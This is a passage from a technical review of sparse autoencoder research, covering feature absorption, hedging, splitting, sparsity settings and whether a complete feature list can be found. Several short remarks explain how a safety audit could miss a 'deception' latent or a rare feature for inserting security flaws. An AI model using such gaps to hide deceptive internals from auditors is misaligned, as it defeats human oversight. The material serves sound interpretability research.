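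An SAE can represent a circle of days with a few latents that serve as coordinates for the whole circle, which Bhalla and colleagues call compact capture, or with a separate latent for each day, which they call shattering. Engels and colleagues had already explained that an SAE is unlikely to use just two latents as coordinates, because both would have to be active at once and the sparsity penalty favours solutions with fewer active latents.

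Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found a mixture of the two patterns, which they call dilution. Each latent responds to part of a curve, and the parts overlap. On the temperature curve in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end, and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but someone reading them in a long list would have no indication that they belong to a single scale.

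Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that reconstruct the activations well, with an explained variance above 0.85, so dilution is not simply a result of poor training. Dilution makes a curve look like a collection of separate features.

Most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. The year 1987 combines "1980s" with "ends in 7", so years, like coloured shapes, suit a flat list better than a tree.

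Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping latents to reassemble the curves, using the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature. Cosines between decoder directions failed to recover the groups, but some measures of which latents fire together succeeded. The test was small, and Engels and colleagues found circles using cosines, so grouping by cosine probably finds some curves and misses others.

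One of the best measures estimates how strongly two latents attract or exclude each other after accounting for the other latents. Applied to a whole dictionary, it recovered known features and revealed a new one, a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. However, latents for different parts of a curve can exclude one another just as those for "dog" and "cat" do, so researchers also need to look at the geometry to tell a curve from a set of sibling categories.

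### The shape of a whole dictionary

Li and colleagues studied how SAE latents are arranged overall in Gemma-2-2b, another small Google model. They took a dictionary of about 16,000 latents from a middle layer and grouped those that tend to fire within the same 256 tokens. With two groups, one responded mainly to code and mathematics and the other to English text. With three, the English group mostly split into a group for short messages and dialogue and a group for scientific papers.

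The researchers formed these groups without using the decoder directions, yet a classifier could predict a latent's group from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. Latents that fire in the same documents therefore tend to have similar directions, contrary to the simplest version of the independent-directions model.

A clustering algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so the successive splits don't show that these groups are the top of a tree. The same algorithm could divide a circle of months into two halves or three arcs. A cluster of code latents also doesn't imply that the network has a "code" feature that fires whenever any of them does. Two latents can fire in the same 256 tokens without ever firing on the same token, so grouping them this way doesn't test for nesting.

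Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen. Two attributes that vary separately would produce this shape. Their first search, among SAE directions, found mostly noise. The parallelograms became much clearer in the model's own activations for words after the researchers used linear discriminant analysis to remove irrelevant differences such as word length. Some improvement was inevitable, because this method selects the dimensions that best separate the labelled relations.

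On the largest scale, the decoder directions vary much more along some axes than others. When the axes are ranked by variance, the variance falls roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. Nested categories could produce this pattern, but so could clusters or curves. The pattern is weaker in the activations themselves, so the SAE may cause part of it. Li and colleagues do not explain why any of these structures form.

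### Object categories or features in general?

Most of the evidence for trees comes from concepts that people had already arranged in a tree. Park and colleagues took their 900 or so concepts from WordNet, which was also the source for Nava and Wyart's trees and for most of the studies of image models. Sakata and colleagues looked beyond WordNet, but many of their examples were named entities such as cities and people. Even the evidence for Xiong's lattice comes from five parts of WordNet, with attributes supplied by GPT-4o.

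WordNet is a reasonable source for testing whether a model represents known categories, but it is a poor sample of features in general because it organises nouns largely into kinds and subkinds. It has no entries for features such as "this bracket needs closing" or "the speaker is being sarcastic", and it doesn't arrange adjectives in the same way. Finding trees among its nouns therefore doesn't show how common trees are among all the features of a language model.

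The evidence for curves has a similar bias. Bhalla and colleagues looked for curves mainly in concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature and age. Engels and colleagues searched more broadly but found few interpretable circles, and they did not know whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

The same concept can also belong to several structures. Tokyo fits in a tree, as a city in Japan, which is in Asia, but it also has a position on a map, given by its latitude and longitude. Other researchers have read these coordinates from language models with linear probes.

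A tree therefore plausibly describes object categories and places within regions, but there is little evidence that it describes features in general. A fairer test would sample latents at random instead of selecting them by topic. For each group of related latents, researchers could then compare how well a tree, a curve and a set of separate attributes predict which latents fire together and how their directions are arranged.

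## How a flat sparse autoencoder distorts nested features

A test on randomly chosen latents would depend on the SAE they came from, and an SAE can distort the relations between features. Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial data, which let them compare each latent with the feature it should match. The main distortion they found is feature absorption, in which the latent for a parent feature does not activate on inputs where the latent for a child feature activates instead.

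### Four features and four latents

The experiment used the four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions described earlier. Each had a direction of length 1 and a strength of 1 whenever it fired. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 fired on 5% each. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature, and the usual L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

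Chanin and colleagues then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, while keeping feature 1's overall firing rate the same. If feature 0 is "animal" and feature 1 is "dog", 20% of inputs now have "animal" alone and 5% have both, as in the nested row of the earlier table. The SAE still recovered the two independent features, but it learned something different for the nested pair.

| Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
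|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | Animals other than dogs | The "animal" direction |
| "Dog" | Dogs | The sum of the "animal" and "dog" directions |

The "animal" latent's decoder direction is exactly right, so the error is in the encoder. The encoder computes the latent's score as the amount of "animal" in the activation minus the amount of "dog", which gives 1 for a cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog.

### Why the absorbed code costs less

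Let a and d be the "animal" and "dog" directions, so that the activation for a dog is a + d. The correct code uses two latents, each with the value 1, and its L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The absorbed code uses one latent, whose direction is (a + d)/√2 because dictionary directions have length 1. Its value must then be √2:

√2 × (a + d)/√2 = a + d

Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, but the absorbed code has a penalty of only 1.41. (The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives 1 because it leaves the absorbed direction at its full length of √2.) Some SAEs avoid the length rule by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction, but Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this leads to the same optimal solutions.

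Averaged over all inputs, absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.27. The saving is small, but no other term in the loss opposes it. Training also doesn't have to pass through a worse solution to get there. Suppose the "dog" latent has taken over a share δ of the "animal" direction. The penalty for a dog is then

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. An SAE that started with the correct features would therefore drift away from them.

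Independent features avoid this distortion because some inputs contain "dog" without "animal". Latents can only add their directions, so a dictionary with a and (a + d)/√2 can't produce d alone. Its best reconstruction of d has a squared error of ½, far more than any possible reduction in the sparsity penalty at the setting Chanin and colleagues used (λ = 0.00003). When "dog" is nested under "animal", every input that contains "dog" also contains "animal", so this error never arises.

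Dorrell proved a more general result, which assumes no particular process behind the data. In a dictionary that is optimal for this loss, no latent turns on only while another is active. The correct code for "animal" and "dog" breaks this rule because its "dog" latent turns on only while "animal" is active, so better training won't recover it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that training can also get stuck in an absorbed solution, because nested concepts create points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone does not reduce the error. They also show that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true features.

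Replacing the L1 penalty with a top-k rule doesn't prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE that kept an average of two latents per activation on data with twelve features. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15%. The correct code needs 2.14 latents on average, which exceeds the limit of two, so the SAE learned the absorbed code, which needs 1.90.

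Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers varied the parent's strength, its latent usually fired weakly alongside the child's to correct the total. The parent's latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at strength 1, and it did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another variant, the child fired without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent had a value of 0.67 when both features were present, so even imperfect nesting produced some absorption.

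### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. "Starts with S" is a parent of every feature for a particular word beginning with S. They gave the model prompts that asked for a word's first letter and trained linear probes to read the letter from the activation at that word. They then looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

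A latent in one layer 3 SAE seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires), was 0.81. The latent fired on most words beginning with S but did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. A different latent, which fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

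The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

Two ablation tests showed that this component affected the model's output. Ablating a latent means setting it to zero and measuring how the output changes. The researchers measured the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent reduced this gap by more than 6 on the scores' logarithmic scale, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, ablating the latent had no significant effect, so its contribution to the spelling had come from the S direction.

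To measure absorption more widely, they looked for words where the probe identified the letter but none of the main latents for that letter activated. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. By this measure, absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number that they trained, with L1 penalties or top-k rules, on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

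The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses a simpler test that needs only labels and latent activations. With letters as parents and two-letter beginnings such as "st" as children, it reports absorption on 35% of a letter's tokens.

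Spelling is only one kind of nesting, so these rates may not apply to categories such as animals. The effect of width still matters for Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that large dictionaries recover both parents and children. A latent can have exactly the parent's direction and still miss many of the parent's cases, so finding the direction is not enough to show that the latent works as a detector.

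### Splitting and hedging

Feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one, is easy to confuse with absorption. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the whole category, and anyone inspecting them can see that they divide it by case. A probe that could use both latents had a clearly higher F1 score than one limited to a single latent. In absorption, the main latent appears to cover the whole category, but it has exceptions that look arbitrary.

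*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a single feature with several dimensions can also split, so splitting doesn't require nesting. Suppose a feature occupies a plane, like the circle of weekdays, and the dictionary has two perpendicular directions for it. A point of length 1 halfway between them needs two latents with values of 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41. A new latent pointing straight at the point would reduce the penalty to 1. The L1 penalty therefore favours extra directions around the circle, by the same factor of √2 by which it favours absorption.

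In feature hedging, an SAE whose dictionary is too small to hold every feature mixes correlated features into one latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with one latent on data with two features. When the features fired independently, the latent matched the more frequent one. When the second feature fired only when the first did, and on 20% of the first one's occurrences, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

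This mixture reduces the reconstruction error. If we again call the features "animal" and "dog" and ignore the SAE's offsets, a latent for "animal" alone misses the "dog" direction on the fifth of animals that are dogs, for an average squared error of 0.20 per animal. The best single direction contains 0.24 parts "dog" to one part "animal", close to the measured quarter, and lowers the error to 0.15. With this direction, the SAE still reconstructs dogs with too little "dog" and now adds a little to every cat.

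Hedging also occurs without nesting. The single latent included some of the second feature when that feature was merely more likely to fire if the first did, although a strong sparsity penalty could prevent this. When the second feature was less likely to fire with the first, the latent included a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty didn't help. SAEs with two latents learned the features correctly in both cases.

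| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Several narrow latents replace a broad one | A broad latent has hidden exceptions | One latent mixes several features |
| Relation between features | Nesting, or one feature with several dimensions | Nesting, or nearly so | Any correlation |
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error with too few latents |
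| Effect of a wider dictionary | More splitting | More absorption | Less hedging |

A researcher who shrinks an SAE to reduce absorption will therefore get more hedging. To measure hedging in language models, the three researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old directions moved along the new ones. One new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use, so it had apparently contained part of the narrower feature. Hedging fell sharply as SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but every SAE still showed some.

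Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for something closer to hedging, in which a shared parent direction replaces the separate children. Suppose k children are active and each has a refinement of length α. Using only the parent direction saves k − 1 latents but leaves a squared error of kα². If each active latent costs λ, merging becomes cheaper when λ exceeds

α²k/(k − 1)

For two children with refinements of length 1, the threshold is 2. In this case the parent absorbs the children, whereas Chanin and colleagues describe children that partly absorb the parent. "Absorption" can therefore refer to opposite errors, so absorption rates from different papers may not be comparable.

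### What a wrong L0 does

Even an SAE with enough latents mixes features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five features that each fired on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average (a true L0 of 2). The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started with the correct features but had an L0 of 1.8, and training mixed some of the first feature into the latents for the other four.

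With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE sometimes has to leave out a feature that is present. If that feature usually occurs with another one, adding some of it to the other feature's latent improves the reconstruction on average. When the correlations were negative, the latents acquired negative amounts of the shared feature for the same reason. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

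A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and by that standard they would reject the correct dictionary. Too low an L0 damaged every latent, while too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct. An SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when the researchers lowered it to 11, but one that started too low did not fully recover when they raised it.

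The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the average absolute cosine between decoder directions, because mixing features makes the directions more alike. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

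The "starts with S" latent came from an SAE with an L0 of 59, so too much sparsity may have caused some of its errors. But the first-letter experiments don't support 200 as a general target. The cleanest letter latents in Gemma-2-2B appeared at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and the best value differed between letters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that at an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fired, on average, on at least half the words for each of almost nine letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others, in which case no single setting will give every latent the right threshold.

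### The geometry each architecture assumes

Absorption, hedging and mixing all occur because the SAE's assumptions don't match the data. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE architecture assumes concepts have a particular geometry. Each latent fires in some region of activation space, and it can match a concept only if that region can take the same shape as the concept's region.

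In a standard SAE, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. It therefore fires for every activation on one side of a flat boundary, and using this architecture means assuming that such a boundary can separate each concept from the rest. With a top-k rule, a latent fires only when its score is among the k largest, so the region where it fires is a set of pyramid-like wedges extending from a common point. This suits concepts that point in different directions. Using a fixed k also means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

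Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, with one cluster for each concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters close to the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the others. Standard SAEs had F1 scores below about 0.5 on one of these clusters, but reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate. In a second experiment, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A top-k SAE captured 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was greater than the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small k suited all five. The researchers' own SAE, designed around distances instead of directions, did well in both experiments, but they do not present it as the best choice for all data.

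Bhalla and colleagues build on this argument by distinguishing methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. Adding directions can produce vectors of any length, while point-based methods produce weighted averages, which stay within the shape the points enclose.

The shape of a latent's region does not explain absorption, however. In the four-feature experiment, the encoder could have used a flat boundary to separate all animals from everything else, but the SAE learned a different boundary because it gave a lower loss. Dorrell's proof reaches the same result without restricting the encoder. Hindupur and colleagues tested only mutually exclusive concepts, so their experiments did not cover parents and children. Their general claim still applies if we extend it to the loss, since penalizing the number or total strength of active latents amounts to assuming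 that no feature regularly implies another.

SAEs can recover features imperfectly even when the linear representation hypothesis holds. Every feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench data is linear, yet the latents of the best SAE they tested had an average F1 score of only about 0.88, while supervised linear probes for the most frequent features scored 0.974. The information was therefore available in linear form. However, these SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which would have caused hedging.

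### Whether absorption reveals a hierarchy

Nesting causes absorption, but finding absorption in a language model supports only part of the claim that the model's features form a tree. If a parent's latent has exceptions and a narrower latent supplies the missing direction, then the narrower feature usually occurs with the parent. The features are therefore nested in terms of which ones fire together.

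After absorption, the dictionary reveals little about the angles between the original feature directions. In the artificial data, the directions for "animal" and "dog" were orthogonal, but after training, the decoder directions of the "animal" and "dog" latents had a cosine of 0.71, the same as that of a parent and a complete child vector in the geometric definition of nesting. A researcher who examined only the dictionary would see a tree geometry that the SAE had created. This happens because the absorbed dictionary lists the complete vector for "dog" where the original data had a refinement, as in the earlier rewriting of a tree as a flat list.

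The "short" latent doesn't closely resemble a parent plus a modest refinement either. If the probe's direction is the parent, a cosine of 0.12 means that the latent's component orthogonal to the parent is about eight times as long as its component along the parent. "Short" is also both an adjective and a word about size, and neither of these categories is nested in the other, so a lattice, which allows a feature to have several parents, would describe it better than a tree.

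Absorption also depends on the text used to train the SAE. If every mention of a village in that text is in French, merging "French" into the village's latent lowers the loss, even though text in other languages could mention the village. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied his conditions on their own training data but violated them more as the data became less similar. Some of the implications that shape a dictionary therefore come from the particular training text, and the network may not rely on them.

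Conversely, a lack of broad latents is not evidence against hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for its letters, its digits and other parts. Dorrell points out that this kind of SAE would produce this split whether or not the network had a general base64 feature.

### Is the absorbed code a fair description?

Absorption is arguably not an error. The absorbed code reconstructs the activation perfectly with fewer latents, and a shorter description that loses nothing seems better. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) makes a similar point about splitting. Its SAEs divided a two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. The property may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's activations.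 *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) judges SAEs by how briefly they describe activations, and treats splitting as undesirable only in some cases.

The reply is right that the absorbed code loses no information. Anyone who knows that the "dog" latent includes "animal" can identify every animal by checking both latents. But the absorbed description is shorter only by a measure that ignores how latents are related. With the frequencies from the four-feature experiment, if we record the two latents separately, the correct code takes an average of 1.10 bits per input to record which latents are on, and the absorbed code takes 1.01. If we record "dog" only when "animal" is on, the correct code takes 0.99 bits, which is also the minimum for the absorbed code. Absorption therefore doesn't shorten a description that includes the hierarchy.

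Absorption can mislead researchers because they usually label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly, then treat the label as a description of when it fires. The absorbed "animal" latent appears to be labelled correctly because every input that activates it contains an animal. In the example, it detects 80% of animals and has an F1 score of 0.89, but it misses every dog. If more child latents absorbed parts of the parent feature, it could miss most animals, and its strongest examples would still all contain animals. In a safety audit, a latent labelled "deception" could fail to fire on one kind of deception, and the auditor would have no reason to suspect it.

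Knowing which latents have absorbed the parent would solve the problem, but the dictionary doesn't include this information. Chanin and colleagues found these latents using a probe trained on labelled examples. An auditor with such a probe could use it instead of the latent.

Absorption also makes edits unreliable. Setting the "animal" latent to zero leaves "animal" in the activation for every dog, and setting the "dog" latent to zero removes "animal" as well. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B reported by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on one for another letter. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. They did not test whether absorption caused this, but it would produce this pattern, because switching off the "starts with S" latent can't change a word where it was already off.

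## Whether a complete list of features can be found

An auditor who checks a neural network's features for signs of deception needs a complete and accurate list of them. The nested-hierarchy and independent-direction models imply different answers about what a complete list would contain and how anyone could tell that an entry is missing.

In the independent-directions model, a complete list has one entry for each of a fixed set of directions. But someone who has found 9,999 of 10,000 features can't use them to find the last one, because it fires independently of them and its direction is unrelated to theirs. In the nested-hierarchy model, a missing child feature leaves evidence where its parent fires, so a researcher knows where to look. But the list may have no natural end. For example, "dog" divides into breeds, breeds into individual dogs, and an individual dog into the same dog on different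 days.

### How a missing feature shows up

Suppose a dictionary contains "animal" but not "dog". As before, "animal" fires on 25% of inputs and "dog" on 5%, and each missed dog adds 1 to the squared error. If "dog" is nested under "animal", the average error is 0.20 on inputs where "animal" fires and 0 everywhere else, which suggests that a kind of animal is missing. If the two features are independent, the average error is 0.05 whether or not "animal" fires. A researcher could still examine the inputs with large errors, but the "animal" latent would not help to find them.

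Nesting has this advantage only if the missing feature has a parent and the dictionary contains that parent. The dictionary probably does, because a parent fires at least as often as its child and SAEs tend to find frequent features first. But some features have no parent. In the standard data set of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, about a third of the features are either outside the trees or at the top of one, and nobody knows the proportion in a real network.

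The parent's latent must also fire on the missing child's inputs. Absorption is less of a problem here than one might expect, because a missing child has no latent that could take over the parent's direction. For example, if there is no "dalmatian" latent and the "dog" latent has absorbed "animal", the "dog" latent still fires on dalmatians.

Rarity is a bigger problem. A child that fires on one in 10,000 of its parent's inputs raises the average error across all of them by only 0.0001, which would be easy to miss among other errors. The parent may also look harmless. A feature for inserting security flaws could belong under "computer code", and an auditor who looks only under "deception" would miss it.

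### Where a list would end

A nested list of features need not be endless, because not every concept is a feature. People can divide the concept "dog" without limit, but a network is finite, and a subdivision counts as a feature only if the network represents it. By the test suggested earlier for lapdogs and red squares, the subdivision must add something of its own to the activation.

A network's tree therefore stops somewhere, but where it stops can depend on the smallest contribution the researcher counts. Suppose every feature has ten children and each refinement is half as long as the one above it. If the top vector has length 1, a researcher who ignores refinements shorter than 0.01 stops after six levels, with about a million features. Lowering the limit to 0.001 adds three levels and lengthens the list to about a billion.

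An SAE's training objective does not supply a better stopping point. An SAE with one latent for every activation in its training data could reconstruct each activation perfectly using a single active latent, but its dictionary would just be a copy of the data.

Independent features have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents, and two must be active to represent a blue square. A dictionary with one latent for each combination has nine, but only one must be active, so a sparsity penalty favours it. A larger SAE would therefore not learn just the six features, even though they are the network's complete list.

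In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah pointed out that if every point on a curved feature counted as a separate feature, there would be infinitely many features. A list that counted each curved feature once could still be finite.

### Recovering 3,200 independent features

Even if a definite list exists, training an SAE may not find it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, with an average of 20 active at once. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

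The researchers compared four architectures. TopK applies the top-k rule to each activation, while BatchTopK applies it across a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and a Matryoshka SAE trains small dictionaries inside larger ones. In one version of the data, all features fired equally often. In the other, their rates ranged from about three in a million to 6%, which is closer to what researchers see in practice.

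| Architecture | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, the three architectures that failed still had an explained variance of about 0.67. When frequencies differed, explained variance was about 0.71, and the SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features.

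An explained variance of 0.67 is unimpressive with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, because some direction is always fairly close to any activation. If we took a dictionary of random directions, chose the one closest to the activation, subtracted its contribution and repeated this 20 times, we would explain roughly 90% of the variance without learning any features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed this effect in SAEs that choose latents one at a time in this way. When they squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well.

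Crowding also makes it hard to tell which features are present. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 disturb the reading of any other feature by about 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. About 40 absent features would then have readings above 1, as would about ten of the 20 present ones. But crowding can't fully explain the failures, because TopK found nearly every direction in the same data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

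The results with unequal rates also show why it is hard to estimate how many features are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Similarly, if two SAEs each found 250 features and had 25 in common, we could estimate a total of 250 × 250/25 = 2,500. This works only if every feature is equally easy to find. If both SAEs found the same 250 frequent features, the estimate would be 250, even with thousands of rare features missing.

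Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, which includes hierarchy and correlations. TopK again came closest to the true features and Matryoshka came last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs did best. Differences in training and in the choice of measure may each explain part of the conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent against its closest feature, while Korznikov and colleagues looked for the latent closest to each feature. An SAE with 4,096 excellent latents would do well on the first measure but could match at most a quarter of 16,384 features.

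It is also unclear whether TopK would do as well on a real network. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on activations from Gemma-2-2B while keeping its decoder directions close to their random starting points, and it scored about the same on common evaluations as an unrestricted one. They concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. This doesn't follow, because the result shows only that the evaluations don't distinguish the two SAEs. The restricted SAE could also learn directions much closer to features than chance. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

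The experiment therefore shows that independent features can be hard to find even when the SAE has the right number of latents and the right L0, but not that nested features would be easier.

### Dark matter

For real networks, researchers have to study what SAEs leave out. In the July 2024 updates, Olah called features that are too rare for an SAE to find the "dark matter" of neural networks. He compared SAEs to a telescope that reveals the brightest stars first. He thought features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find unless the methods became orders of magnitude more efficient. He suspected that these rare features could be the vast majority, though less important because they are uncommon. They could still matter for a safety audit, since a dangerous behaviour might appear only in rare circumstances.

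Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used "dark matter" for everything an SAE fails to reconstruct. They asked how much of this error a linear function of the original activation could predict. If an activation is (x₁, x₂, x₃) and the dictionary covers only the first two directions, the error is (0, 0, x₃), which is a linear function of the activation. Missing features produce such error if their directions are well separated from those in the dictionary. The SAE's own mistakes, such as a latent firing at the wrong strength, are harder to predict linearly because they depend on thresholds.

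The researchers tested public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitting the linear function on 150,000 activations and checking it on 97,000 others. It predicted 15 to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained for most SAEs.

In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. If that trend continued, part of the error would remain even in a much larger dictionary. Larger SAEs also mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. A more powerful encoder with the same dictionary reduced the total error slightly but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

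Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of missing features and of dense signals that no sparse dictionary could capture, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the unpredictable part. To check this, they trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so the unpredictable part may also contain missing features.

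The method's accuracy also depends on how the features are arranged. It worked on artificial activations built from SAE latents with a known amount of added noise. But when the features were instead 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, it misclassified the error even though there was no noise. This way of dividing the error could be misleading if a network's missing features overlap heavily with the ones already found.

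A small reconstruction error would not show that a list of features is complete. Suppose about 60 features of equal strength are active on each token, and an SAE misses a million features that each fire once in ten million tokens. On average, only 0.1 of the missing features is active on each token, so together they account for about 0.2% of the variance, and the SAE could still explain the other 99.8%.

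### Common curves and rare features

Rare features may also lose out to common ones when an SAE has a limited number of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a division of N latents among features. If feature i fires with probability pᵢ and causes a loss of L(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents, the total loss is

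p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

They assume that training finds the best division, that each latent serves only one feature, and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. They acknowledge that absorption violates these assumptions.

If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each. The best SAE covers the N most frequent features, and every additional latent finds a new one. A curve, however, can use many latents, each covering a shorter stretch. Two exponents, α and β, then determine the outcome:

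pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)),  L(n) ∝ n^(−β)

A larger α means frequency falls faster from common features to rare ones. A larger β means the loss on a curve falls faster as latents are added. In the best division of latents, moving one to another feature can't reduce the total loss, so nᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that find new features falls towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, and ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. A single curve can cause this problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, where the most frequent feature was a curve with a β far below α and all the others were single directions, 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million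 latents were all used to represent the curve.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody has reliable values for either exponent. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of public Gemma SAEs by how often they fire. Frequency fell with rank roughly as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 to 0.74, and they suggested an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 on that basis. But in their formula this exponent is 1 + α, so the measurements would make α negative, which the theory does not allow. Latents may also fire at different rates from the features they are supposed to match. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models' loss falls as the models grow, gives an α between 0.07 and 0.34.

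To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, below all their estimates of α. But when the points could also vary in distance from the centre, as they would if the feature varied in strength, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Extra latents would then go to new features. The researchers consider this the strongest argument that curves are not a serious problem, because the circles found in language models do vary in this way.

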